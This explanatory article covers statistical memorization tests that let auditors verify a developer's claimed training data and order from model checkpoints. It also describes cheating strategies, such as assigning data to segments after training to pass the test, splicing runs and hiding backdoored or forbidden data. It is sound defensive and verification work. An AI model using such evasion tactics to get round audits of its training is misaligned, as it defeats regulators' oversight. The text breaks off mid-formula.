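# Memorization tests for verifying a model's training data and detecting spliced or interpolated checkpoints

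## The problem of checking a claimed training record

Memorization tests are statistical checks on a developer's account of how it trained a machine learning model. A developer may say that it trained a model on certain data in a certain order, and provide checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, as evidence. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and an outsider can test the developer's account by measuring this difference in each checkpoint. The tests require much less computation than repeating the training. They can also expose some kinds of fabricated evidence, such as a set of checkpoints that joins two separate training runs as if they were one, or a checkpoint made by averaging two others.

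Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed the core of these tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which came out as a preprint in July 2023 and in revised form at the NeurIPS conference that year. A trainer (research papers usually say "prover") trains a model and makes a claim about its training data, and a verifier checks that claim.

### What a training record contains

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose a trainer has 400 recipes and wants a small model that can write more of them. One recipe contains "add a pinch of salt", and at some point in training the model gives "salt" a probability of 25% after "add a pinch of". The loss measures how far this prediction falls short. It is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the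 model gave to the actual next word, here −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the model later gives "salt" 30%, the loss on that word drops to about 1.20. The loss on a recipe is the average loss over all its words.

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, say ten recipes, works out in which direction a change of the weights would reduce the average loss on them, and moves the weights a little that way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

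Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇L

where W stands for all the weights together, ∇L is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in the batch's loss) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

The model goes through the 400 recipes once in forty steps. The trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before the first step and after every ten steps. The five checkpoints are W₀ to W₄. The data used between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. Segment 1 is recipes 1 to 100, and W₁ is the checkpoint saved after it. The training record is everything the trainer hands over to support its claim: the data, their order, the checkpoints, and settings such as the learning rate and random seeds.

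Real records have the same structure. In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs, so an honest trainer has to do little more than keep the record.

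### Who would want the record checked

An auditor who examines only the finished model can miss abilities that its developer has hidden. Knowing the training data gives the auditor a better idea of where to look, but a developer who reports that data can lie about it. Choi and colleagues list six things an auditor might want to establish, and a reason the developer might lie about each.

| What the verifier wants to know | Why a trainer might lie |
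|---|---|
| Did the data include a forbidden kind of material, such as texts on writing cyber-exploits? | To claim that the model lacks an ability, and so avoid scrutiny |
| Did the trainer use more data, and so more computing power, than it reported? | To stay below a threshold that triggers oversight |
| Did training start from fresh weights or from an earlier model? | To hide earlier data and computation, or to profit from someone else's work |
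| Does the model contain a backdoor, an improbable input that sets off forbidden behavior? | To hide an ability, or to gain access to systems that the model will guard |
| Did the trainer use at least as much data as it claims, for example for safety training? | To save money, or to keep required data out of the model |
| Did the data include one particular item? | To conceal the use of copyrighted or unvetted material |

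Most of these lies understate what went into the model, but the one about safety training overstates it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged a similar overstatement by IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. IntelliVision advertised that it had trained its system on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it used images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images. The case ended in a settlement, which Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates to January 2025, so the allegation was not proven.

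In January 2026 the head of another AI company accused the South Korean firm Upstage of starting its model Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model's weights. He pointed to a similarity of 96.8% in certain parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. If he was right, Upstage had broken the rule of a government program that developers build their models from scratch. The next day Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reported, though showing records to an audience does not test them. The accuser apologized. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* cites experts who thought the affair showed the lack of a comprehensive verification protocol that the public and the market would accept.

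States may one day need such tests to check each other's claims. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes two kinds of verifier: a government that oversees companies within its borders, and a foreign government or international body that monitors an arms-control agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists retraining parts of a run and memorization tests among the tools for monitoring such an agreement.

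### Why the verifier does not simply repeat the training

Shavit gives four reasons why the obvious check, retraining the model from the record and comparing the weights, is unworkable. The trainer will probably refuse to reveal its data and weights. Retraining takes as much compute as the original run. Two runs from the same record do not produce the same weights. Even an exact match would not prove the record true, because the trainer may have built a false record that leads to the same weights.

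A neutral computing cluster that both sides trust might solve the confidentiality problem. In Shavit's proposal, the trainer supplies the real data to the cluster and the verifier sees only the test results. Choi and colleagues instead assume a verifier who may see everything and keeps it secret. They consider cost the decisive objection to repeating the whole training run, because a government that audited this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

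Retraining can fail to reproduce a run because computers round the results of calculations with fractions, which makes the order of operations matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains, the order in which the partial sums are added differs between GPU types. Each discrepancy is tiny, but discrepancies can accumulate because every training step builds on the one before.

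Jia and colleagues measured how much a repeated training run can differ from the original. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 passes over its data, then trained it again with the same starting weights, batches and settings. They compared the distance between the two models' final weights with the distance between two models that had the same design and dataset but different starting weights and batches. The ratio was 0.955, so the repeat was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. Over a single step, the ratio was about 0.001. Software that forces a fixed order of operations lowered the whole-run ratio to 0.569, but it made training much slower and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

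Engineers have since made progress on this problem. *Verde* (2025) presents a software library that controls the order of operations across different hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports reproducing large matrix multiplications from Nvidia GPUs bit for bit on an ordinary processor, if one knows which GPU did the work. *Hawkeye* still describes verification that withstands hardware noise as an urgent research challenge, and solving it would not reduce the amount of computation that checking requires.

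In principle, the trainer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it carried out the computation correctly, which would keep the data private and spare the verifier from repeating the computation. Choi and colleagues judged such methods impractically slow in 2023, and more recent papers largely agree. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be feasible for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, say such proofs are usually too slow to be practical.

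### From proving work to proving data

The idea of checking a training record piece by piece comes from Proof-of-Learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and the verifier repeats a few selected stretches of the training. Jia and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to establish whether someone did the work of training. A company whose model has leaked may need to show that it, rather than the thief, trained the model. A company that outsources training to other people's computers wants to know that they did the job.

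In the recipe example, the verifier would load W₁, train on recipes 101 to 200 in the reported order with the reported settings, and compare the result with the reported W₂. Hardware noise would produce a small gap, but a large one is evidence against the record. This method, called segment retraining, works where full repetition fails because noise has little time to build up within one segment and the verifier retrains only the segments it picks. Jia and colleagues recommend picking those with the largest weight changes, where a forger's errors should be easiest to see.

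*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a match on retraining establishes only that the next checkpoint is plausible, given the previous one and the stated data. *SciCheck* (2026) summarizes later research on attacks that exploit the scheme's weaknesses, in which an adversary can construct logs that pass the check with less compute than honest training would take. Choi and colleagues describe one method that needs no mathematical ingenuity. The verifier has enough compute to retrain only a tiny fraction of the segments, so a trainer who falsifies a modest share of them will probably escape detection. Memorization tests are meant to close that gap by using little enough compute to run on every segment.

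Shavit applied the idea to regulation. In his design, firmware on AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and the chip's owner must later produce a training record that accounts for the snapshot. He named the task of checking such records Proof-of-Training-Transcript and left it as an open problem. His later paper with Choi and Duvenaud addresses a closely related problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, which does not require the verifier to confirm the settings.

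Both tasks are harder than Proof-of-Learning, which guards against someone who wants credit for work they did not do. In that setting, a forgery that costs more than honest training is no threat. But a trainer with forbidden data to hide has already paid for one training run and may be willing to pay for a second to cover it up. Unlike a thief, it also knows the true record and can change only the parts it needs to conceal. The claim itself is also more demanding. If the trainer of the recipe model slipped in fifty pages on explosives, it still did all the work it reported, and those pages would not affect an ownership dispute, but they may be exactly what a regulator is looking for. Proving that the work was done does not establish which data was used, whereas a method that establishes the data also establishes the work, because the amount of computation follows from the size of the dataset.

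The verifier has one advantage. As Shavit notes, the trainer must commit to a record before knowing which tests the verifier will run, and the verifier can keep some of them secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### What counts as a proof of training data

Choi and colleagues define Proof-of-Training-Data as a pair of procedures, one for the trainer and one for the verifier. The trainer uses dataset D\* and settings M\* and obtains the final weights W\*, together with some evidence of the computation, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. The procedures must then meet two requirements:

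- If the trainer reports D\* truthfully, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the trainer reports any other dataset D, with whatever settings and checkpoints it can feasibly compute, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

The error rates δ₁ and δ₂ are far below one half. They account for randomness from hardware noise, the verifier's choice of what to inspect, and the cheater's methods.

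Nobody has a protocol that provably meets this definition, and Choi and colleagues do not claim to have one. Taken literally, the second requirement covers a record that is wrong about a single recipe, which a check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss. Choi and colleagues aim to catch records that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data. They also assume that a trainer will lie only if it expects to go undetected, so a good chance of detection may be enough to deter it.

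In the July 2023 preprint, Choi and colleagues split the task into two conditions. Uniqueness means that the trainer cannot find a second dataset from which honest training would also lead to W\*. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the claimed data. The conference version lists types of attack instead, but the two conditions explain why the verifier needs two sorts of defense. Suppose the trainer of the recipe model declares that W₄ was its random starting point and that it took no training steps. This record is consistent, so retraining will not find a fault in it. The verifier can exclude it only with a rule about which training runs are acceptable, such as one requiring a starting point that the trainer cannot choose freely. For faithfulness, the verifier can use evidence from the checkpoints, such as how strongly each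 one has memorized the data that supposedly produced it.

The conference version names four ways a record can be false. The first violates uniqueness, and the other three violate faithfulness.

- Another dataset fits: the trainer constructs different data, with settings and checkpoints to match, from which real training would also end in W\*.
- Skipped data: the trainer reports all 400 recipes but trained on only some of them.
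- Undisclosed data: the trainer used everything it reports and further material that it leaves out of the record.
- Checkpoints that training did not produce: the trainer reports W₂ and W₃ as neighbors although no training run led from one to the other.

A trainer can also both omit and add data. If it replaces twenty recipes in a segment with twenty pages of something else, the segment still has the right number of examples, so a check on quantity alone would not detect the change.

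## How strongly a model remembers the data it has just seen

If the trainer of the recipe model used recipes 101 to 200 between checkpoints W₁ and W₂, then W₂ should predict those recipes better than W₁ does. An improvement alone proves little, because training on any hundred recipes makes a model better at recipes in general. The verifier has to separate this general gain from the gain specific to the recipes trained on, using a held-out set as the baseline. A held-out set contains data that comes from the same source but was not used in training.

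### The memorization score and the memorization delta

Choi and colleagues define the memorization score of a data point d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on the held-out set at W) − (loss on d at W)

A positive score means that the model predicts the point better than it predicts the average held-out text. The memorization delta is the change in a point's score from one checkpoint to the next:

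ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the recipe trainer set aside twenty more recipes as a held-out set, and the average loss on them is 2.50 at W₁ and 2.40 at W₂. The verifier looks at three recipes from the training record. The record lists pancakes and fish sauce in segment 2 and boiled rice in segment 3, which the model had not yet reached at W₂.

| Recipe | Segment | Loss at W₁ | Loss at W₂ | Score at W₁ | Score at W₂ | Delta |
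|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 2 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Fermented fish sauce | 2 | 3.10 | 2.91 | −0.60 | −0.51 | +0.09 |
| Boiled rice | 3 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At W₂, boiled rice has the highest score although the model has never trained on it, and fish sauce has the lowest although the model has just seen it. This is because a single score mostly reflects how easy a text is to predict, and the rice recipe is short and formulaic while the fish sauce recipe is full of rare words. The delta removes this difference by comparing each recipe with itself. It equals the drop in loss on the recipe minus the drop in loss on the held-out set, which is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 for pancakes and 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 for boiled rice.

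In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) use the same arithmetic to study memorization in language models. They take it from econometrics, where it is called difference-in-differences. A researcher compares the change in a group that received a treatment with the change in a group that did not. Here the treatment is training on the text. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.

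This assumption often fails for a single recipe. If segment 2 contains ten other rice dishes, the loss on the boiled rice recipe may fall by more than the held-out average, making its delta positive even though the model has not trained on that recipe. These errors largely cancel out over many data points, so the tests rely on averages.

Even on average, the score requires a stronger assumption about the data than the delta does. Lesci and colleagues note that comparing scores requires the training data and the held-out set to have the same distribution. For example, a developer may remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out set, which can make one set harder than the other at every checkpoint. The delta requires only that the model's performance on the two sets would improve in parallel.

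### Other measures of memorization

In discussions of copyright and privacy, memorization often means verbatim recall. A text counts as extractable if the model, given its first k tokens, correctly predicts the next ℓ. The fish sauce recipe in the table is far from extractable, since the model still predicts it less well than most recipes. Lesci and colleagues add that a test of extractability assumes the model could not have produced the text without training on it. That is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but a model can complete "preheat the oven to" without having memorized any particular recipe.

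Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measure memory of secrets that the tester plants in the training data. One such sentence, called a canary, is "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester ranks all possible nine-digit endings by how probable the model finds them, and computes

exposure = log₂(number of possible endings) − log₂(rank of the planted ending)

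With a billion possible endings, a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks thousandth has an exposure of about 20. Ranking, like the delta, corrects for how probable a phrase would be if the model had not trained on it. A decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare a canary with alternatives of the same form. A verifier who tests ordinary recipes has no list of equivalent alternatives, and instead compares each recipe's probability under the current model with its probability under an earlier checkpoint.

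*The Secret Sharer* contains an early observation of the effect that the memorization tests exploit. Carlini and colleagues put a canary near the beginning of a small collection of news text and kept the order the same in every pass. Exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch with the canary, then fell, with fluctuations, over the following batches. Choi and colleagues describe local memorization as previously undocumented to the best of their knowledge. They studied ordinary text in much larger models, but *The Secret Sharer* had already shown the rise and fall for one planted sentence in a network with about 600,000 weights.

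Choi and colleagues consider counterfactual memorization the closest relative of their score. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced it to filter out what a model could have learned from many texts, such as general knowledge. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition, which in words is

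mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

The averages are over random subsets of the data and the randomness of training. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from 400 trained models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). For each text, they split the models into those trained on it and those that were not. The most strongly memorized texts tended to be unconventional, such as tables, multilingual text and passages in capitals.

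This directly shows what training on a text changes, but it is impractical for a verifier who lacks the resources to repeat even one training run, let alone 400. Lesci and colleagues raise a second objection, that an average over many runs describes a type of model, whereas a verifier wants to know about one particular model. The memorization score uses a single run and replaces the models that never trained on x with the held-out set.

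Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given item was in a given model's training data. A memorization test is used for the narrower task of deciding whether a large group of items (a segment) entered the model between two given checkpoints. The evidence from each item can be very weak, because the verifier can combine evidence from thousands of items.

### The diagonal pattern in GPT-2

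Choi and colleagues looked for the effect in their 18-segment GPT-2 run. They trained the model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for slightly less than one pass, so no segment was repeated. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps and then declined gradually to a tenth of that.

A memorization heat map shows the average memorization score of each segment's data at each checkpoint, with segments as rows and checkpoints as columns. In row 5, the scores stay near the held-out level through checkpoint 4 because the model has not yet trained on segment 5. The score jumps to its highest value at checkpoint 5, saved right after that segment, and gradually declines from checkpoint 6 onward. The peak moves one column to the right with each following row, so the peaks form a diagonal.

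The map has to be read along the rows, because each row follows the same texts through time and their difficulty affects every cell in it about equally. The cells in a column cover different texts at one moment, so a segment with easier texts will stand out for that reason alone.

The effect is small, with the highest average scores in the GPT-2 map at about 0.06. A loss 0.05 lower corresponds to a probability about 5% higher in relative terms, so a word the model would otherwise give 25% gets 26.3%. Choi and colleagues also plotted the raw loss, but on a color scale from about 4 to 10, where differences of a few hundredths are nearly invisible. Subtracting the held-out average makes them visible, and the delta makes them clearer still.

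The average could come from a few texts that the model remembers very well. To rule this out, Choi and colleagues compared each point's delta with the median delta of the held-out set. If the model had no memory of a segment, about half of the segment's points should lie above that median. In most cells on the diagonal, more than half did, and in the clearest cells 80% or more did. Elsewhere in the map the share fell as low as about 20%, which is consistent with a segment quickly losing some of its advantage once training moves on to other data. Because most individual points show the effect, a small random sample of a segment is enough to detect it.

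Memorization is least clear at the first checkpoint. During the first thousand steps, the model goes from random guessing to a rough command of English. The loss falls steeply on every text, but individual deltas range over several units of loss, compared with a few tenths at checkpoint 9. Segment 1 still has the largest share of points above the median at checkpoint 1, but only narrowly.

Two further experiments tested what the diagonal depends on. In the first, Choi and colleagues cut the data into segments using a random order that the trainer had not used. Each false segment mixed examples from all the true ones, so no checkpoint should have remembered any one false segment better than the others. The diagonal disappeared, and the scores varied by only about 0.002, roughly a thirtieth of the range in the real map. The pattern therefore depends on the order of the data, not just on training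 on web text. A later section describes a significance test based on this comparison.

In the second, they trained GPT-2 for two passes over the same data, with a new random order for the second pass, which began after checkpoint 9. The diagonal continued through the second pass, which shows that a model still becomes temporarily better at a text when it trains on that text again.

### Model size and the stage of training

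Choi and colleagues also examined Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, because a pattern found only in one small model they had trained themselves would be a weak basis for a verification method. EleutherAI published the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, so outsiders can check the record of the training run. Choi and colleagues used the models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, all trained on the deduplicated version of the Pile, a large text collection.

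They looked at blocks of about 19 neighboring checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the 143,000-step runs. The table below gives approximate maxima, read from the color scales of their plots, for samples of 10% of each segment. The last column would be about 50% if the models had no memory of a segment.

| Model and part of the run | Highest average score | Highest share of points above the held-out median |
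|---|---|---|
| 70M, beginning | 0.03 | 80% |
| 70M, middle | 0.02 | 65% |
| 70M, end | 0.012 | 51.5% |
| 410M, middle | 0.04 | 80% |
| 1B, middle | 0.07 | 80% |
| 1B, end | 0.025 | 90% |

The effect is clearer in the larger models. In the smallest, the 70M model, it nearly vanishes by the end of training, and some segments no longer peak at the right checkpoint. The 1B model's scores also shrink toward the end, but its diagonal remains easy to see. A small gain is detectable as long as the loss on individual texts does not fluctuate much between checkpoints, but in the 70M model these fluctuations grew during training. Lesci and colleagues cite earlier research that found training instability in the two smallest Pythia models, which may partly explain this.

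How much data the verifier needs depends on the same balance. In GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models, the pattern was visible in a 1% sample and to some extent in a 0.1% sample. For GPT-2, 0.1% of a segment is about 490,000 tokens, as much text as the model processed in one training step. Average scores are noisy in a sample this small, because a few unusually hard texts can shift a row up or down. But the shift is nearly the same at every checkpoint, so it does not necessarily move the peak.

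Lesci and colleagues extended these measurements to Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights, with even smaller samples. They treated the data from every 1,000 steps, about a million sequences of 2,048 tokens, as one group, and sampled only 100 sequences from each, plus 2,000 from the held-out set. They still found some memory of every group right after the model had trained on it. This memory was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the 70M model showed none that lasted beyond the first checkpoint. The profiles of different models were similar enough that the 410M model's could be used to predict the 12B model's. A verifier might therefore be able to use a small, cheap model to estimate what an honest heat map of a large one should look like.

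The larger Pythia models may remember more partly because they trained on less data for their size. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is some 4,300 tokens per weight for the 70M model and 300 for the 1B model. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found that models retain less of their training data when they train on more tokens per weight. If this explains part of the difference between sizes, a large model that trains on an unusually large dataset could have a fainter diagonal than its size suggests.

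The last Pythia checkpoints also come from a second pass over the training data. Lesci and colleagues point out that models trained on the deduplicated Pile began this pass after about 95,000 steps. The 70M model's weak results at the end of training therefore come from data it had already trained on once, when the learning rate was also low. The two-pass GPT-2 experiment suggests that repetition alone does not remove the diagonal, so the learning rate is a more likely cause.

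### Why the memory fades

After the model has trained on a batch, thousands of later steps adjust the weights to fit other batches. The model retains the patterns that the early batch shares with the rest of the data, because later batches reinforce them. It gradually loses details specific to the early batch, which get no such reinforcement.

Bergsma and colleagues studied what a model still remembers at the end of training. They measured the finished model's loss on each training batch and plotted the losses in the order the model had trained on the batches. They drew about 600 of these curves, for models of 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. On batches a model had forgotten, its loss was about the same as on text it had never trained on.

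Part of the explanation lies in AdamW, the standard method for updating the weights of language models. It shrinks all weights slightly at every step before adding the new update:

Wₜ = (1 − ηλ) Wₜ₋₁ − η uₜ

Here η is the learning rate, uₜ is a direction that AdamW computes from recent gradients, and λ is the weight decay, which controls the shrinking. Because every later step shrinks the earlier contributions, the final weights are a kind of moving average of all the updates. In a run of T steps, the coefficient of update i in this average is

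cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the contributions of earlier updates by one part in ten thousand. About 90% of an update's contribution remains after 1,000 steps and about 37% after 10,000, so weight decay alone would make the model's memory of a segment fade quite slowly.

Bergsma and colleagues identify a second cause. An update lowers the loss on its batch given the values of all the other weights at that moment. As those weights change, the same contribution fits the batch less and less well, even if it is still present in the average. They combine both causes in a formula for the shape of the curve, where 1 is the loss on a forgotten batch and lower values mean better retention:

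predicted loss = 1 − c(t)ᵖ × tᵐ

The variable t is the point in training at which the model trained on the batch, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The exponent p is fixed at 0.5, and m is larger when the model forgets early data more thoroughly. Bergsma and colleagues used models with 111 million weights to estimate how m depends on the training settings. The resulting predictions had about a 98% correlation with the shapes of the measured curves for models of up to 3.3 billion weights.

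According to this account, a higher learning rate makes the model learn more from the current batch but also makes the following batches overwrite that memory faster. Lesci and colleagues observed both effects in Pythia. The peak in memorization right after training on a batch rose and fell with the learning rate, but at the end of the first pass the models remembered the most recent data best. They suggest that the lower learning rate late in the pass slowed the overwriting.

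When the learning rate approaches zero, however, the model hardly learns from new data. Bergsma and colleagues found that in runs whose rate declined to zero, models best retained the data they saw slightly before the end and retained almost nothing from the last batches. They use this to explain why ending training with grade-school math problems helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. For the larger model, this phase lasted about three steps, at a learning rate near zero.

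A verifier who tests a segment from such a phase would find little memorization even if the trainer reported the data truthfully. Choi and colleagues also observed weaker memorization near the end of training and attributed it to the shrinking learning rate. A faint diagonal in the last few rows is therefore weak evidence that the training record is false, unless the verifier knows the learning rate and what an honest run at that rate looks like.

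*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) shows that models of this general kind can retain an example forever in the worst case, although standard image, speech and language models do forget over time. Models trained for many passes on a small dataset are especially likely to be exceptions. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers five times and looked for examples that, once learned, were never misclassified again in any of the runs. These made up 91.7% of MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, and 31.3% of CIFAR-10, a more varied set of photographs. Such examples may leave no clear peak at any one checkpoint in the later passes. Choi and colleagues tested only language models and expect that the tests may need adjustment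 for image models that train on less data for many passes.

### Data that returns in a fixed cycle

The diagonal pattern depends on a model not improving on a segment until it trains on that segment. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes an exception in language models trained repeatedly on documents in the same order. In large models, the loss on a document rose after the model trained on it, but began to fall again while the model was still training on other documents, before that document came back. Smaller models did not show this anticipatory recovery.

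Suppose the recipe model were large enough to behave this way, and its trainer went through segments 1 to 4 repeatedly in the same order. During the second round, the loss on segment 3 might start to fall while the model was training on segment 2. Row 3 of the heat map would then show a positive delta one checkpoint too early. The delta at the correct checkpoint would be smaller, because part of the gain had already occurred, but it could still be the peak, because training on the segment itself improves the loss most directly. A verifier could mistake the early rise for a sign that the trainer had used segment 3 earlier than it claimed.

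The two-pass GPT-2 experiment does not show how serious this problem is, because Choi and colleagues shuffled the data again before the second pass. Shuffling before every pass is also the obvious remedy, since no document then has a fixed place in the sequence. A verifier can require this if the rules for an acceptable training run specify how the trainer orders the data.

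## Testing whether the claimed data order was followed

A faint diagonal in a heat map can be hard to tell from noise, but a verifier has to either accept or reject the training record. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a significance test, which gives the probability that a random order would fit the checkpoints at least as well as the claimed order.

### Counting points above the median

For a checkpoint Wᵢ, the verifier proceeds as follows:

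1. Draw a random sample from all the training data, compute each point's memorization delta at Wᵢ, and find the median.
2. Draw n points at random from the data that the trainer reports for segment i.
3. Count how many of these n points have a delta above the median. Call this number t.
4. Compute the probability of getting at least t heads in n tosses of a fair coin:

p = [C(n, t) + C(n, t+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

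Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. The coin represents a reported order unrelated to the real one. In that case segment i is a random selection from the dataset, so each of its points has an even chance of lying above the median. If the trainer really used segment i just before saving Wᵢ, more than half of its points should lie above the median.

Suppose a verifier checks a record with 18 checkpoints and samples 60 points from each segment (the counts here are invented). At one checkpoint, 33 of the 60 points lie above the median. Chance alone would put at least that many above it about one time in four (p is about 0.26), so the result is weak evidence. Over all 18 checkpoints, 594 of the 1,080 points lie above the median. The share is still 55%, but p is now about 0.0006, because chance typically moves the share by about 6.5 percentage points in a sample of 60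 and by only 1.5 points in a sample of 1,080.

A verifier needs far fewer points when memorization is stronger. A share of 80%, about what the clearest cells of the GPT-2 diagonal showed against the held-out median, would be 48 of 60 points, which gives a p-value of about two in a million. With a share of 51.5%, the most that the 70M Pythia model reached at the end of training, a verifier would need roughly 10,000 points from a segment to expect a p-value of 0.001.

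In this test, a small p-value supports the trainer's claimed order, and a large one leaves it unproven. The threshold for p limits how often a random order passes. How often an honest trainer fails depends on how strongly the model memorizes its data and how many points are sampled. Because an honest trainer can fail, Choi and colleagues do not reject a record after one failure. The verifier first repeats the test with more points. If the segment fails again, the verifier either investigates further, for instance by retraining the segment, or rejects the record.

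Pooling the checkpoints makes the test more sensitive but can hide a false segment. If 17 honest segments each have 36 of 60 points above the median and a fabricated one has 30, the pooled total is 642 of 1,080, and the p-value is below one in a billion. The verifier also has to check each segment separately, as the full protocol requires.

The test compares a segment's points with the rest of the training data because a claim about data order implies that those points have left a fresher trace in the model than data from other segments. Comparing them with the held-out set would show only whether they had left some trace. Choi and colleagues add that a quantile other than the median might make the test more efficient, depending on how the deltas are spread.

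Their outline of the full protocol compares only the losses at Wᵢ, whereas their definition of the test also subtracts the losses at the previous checkpoint. The comparison without subtraction is still valid if the order is random, since every segment then contains a similar mix of easy and hard texts. But the differences in difficulty would obscure much of the signal, so the version with subtraction should need fewer data points.

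### When points are not independent

The coin calculation treats the points as independent. Near-duplicates seem to break this assumption, because the model's losses on five versions of the same pancake recipe will rise and fall together. Whether that matters depends on how the trainer shuffled the data.

If every recipe gets its own random position, near-duplicates do not make a random order more likely to pass. The deltas at a checkpoint are fixed, with half of them above the median, and an unrelated order draws some of them at random. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for the tests in the next section, which compare a training order with a single model. If the developer shuffled the data, the p-values are exact whatever the data contain, even for a random subsample.

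The calculation overstates the evidence when similar points stay together. Suppose a trainer cuts each cookbook into nine pieces and shuffles the cookbooks but not the pieces, so that all nine pieces of a cookbook fall in the same segment. In the extreme case, all nine also fall on the same side of the median. The 1,080 points in the example then amount to only 120 independent ones, of which 66 lie above the median, and the correct p is about 0.16 rather than 0.0006.

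The verifier can avoid this by sampling only one piece per cookbook or by replacing the coin with simulated shuffles, as in the framework of Kuditipudi and colleagues. For the simulation, the verifier generates, say, 999 random orders with the trainer's shuffling procedure and counts the points above the median for each. If the reported order has a higher count than all of them, p is 0.001. This takes no further training, but the verifier needs each sampled point's loss at every checkpoint, because a random order can place the point in any segment.

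Near-duplicates in different segments cause the opposite problem. If a recipe in segment 3 has a near-duplicate in segment 2, the model has already learned most of it before segment 3 begins, so the recipe's delta at W₃ will be small. The earlier copy also improves at W₃, although the record places it in segment 2. Both effects bring the share closer to 50%, so an honest trainer with a badly deduplicated dataset could fail the test.

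Developers often train in phases with different kinds of data, such as general web text followed by mathematics. During the mathematics phase, the model improves on mathematical texts in general, including ones it has not trained on yet, so comparing them with the web text would show only that the phases differ. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that their tests still apply if the developer shuffles within each phase and the tester considers the order within that phase. The same restriction would make sense here.

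### Why the trainer must not choose the order

All these p-values assume that the reported order is related to the checkpoints only through training. A dishonest trainer can violate this assumption by making up the order after training. Suppose it trained the recipe model on 400 pages of forbidden material and wants to report 400 harmless recipes instead. It computes every recipe's delta at the four checkpoints W₁ to W₄ and assigns each recipe to a segment where its delta is high. If the deltas vary independently between checkpoints, about 15 of every 16 recipes will be above the median at least once. The trainer can therefore find a suitable segment for almost all of them, and the record will pass the test even though the model trained on none of the recipes.

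The remedy is a committed data order, which the trainer must compute from the dataset by a fixed public rule. The rule uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, but the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a number that begins with d7a8fbb3 in hexadecimal. Adding a period to the end of the sentence gives a number that begins with ef537f25.

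Choi and colleagues compute a seed from the hashes of all the data points:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

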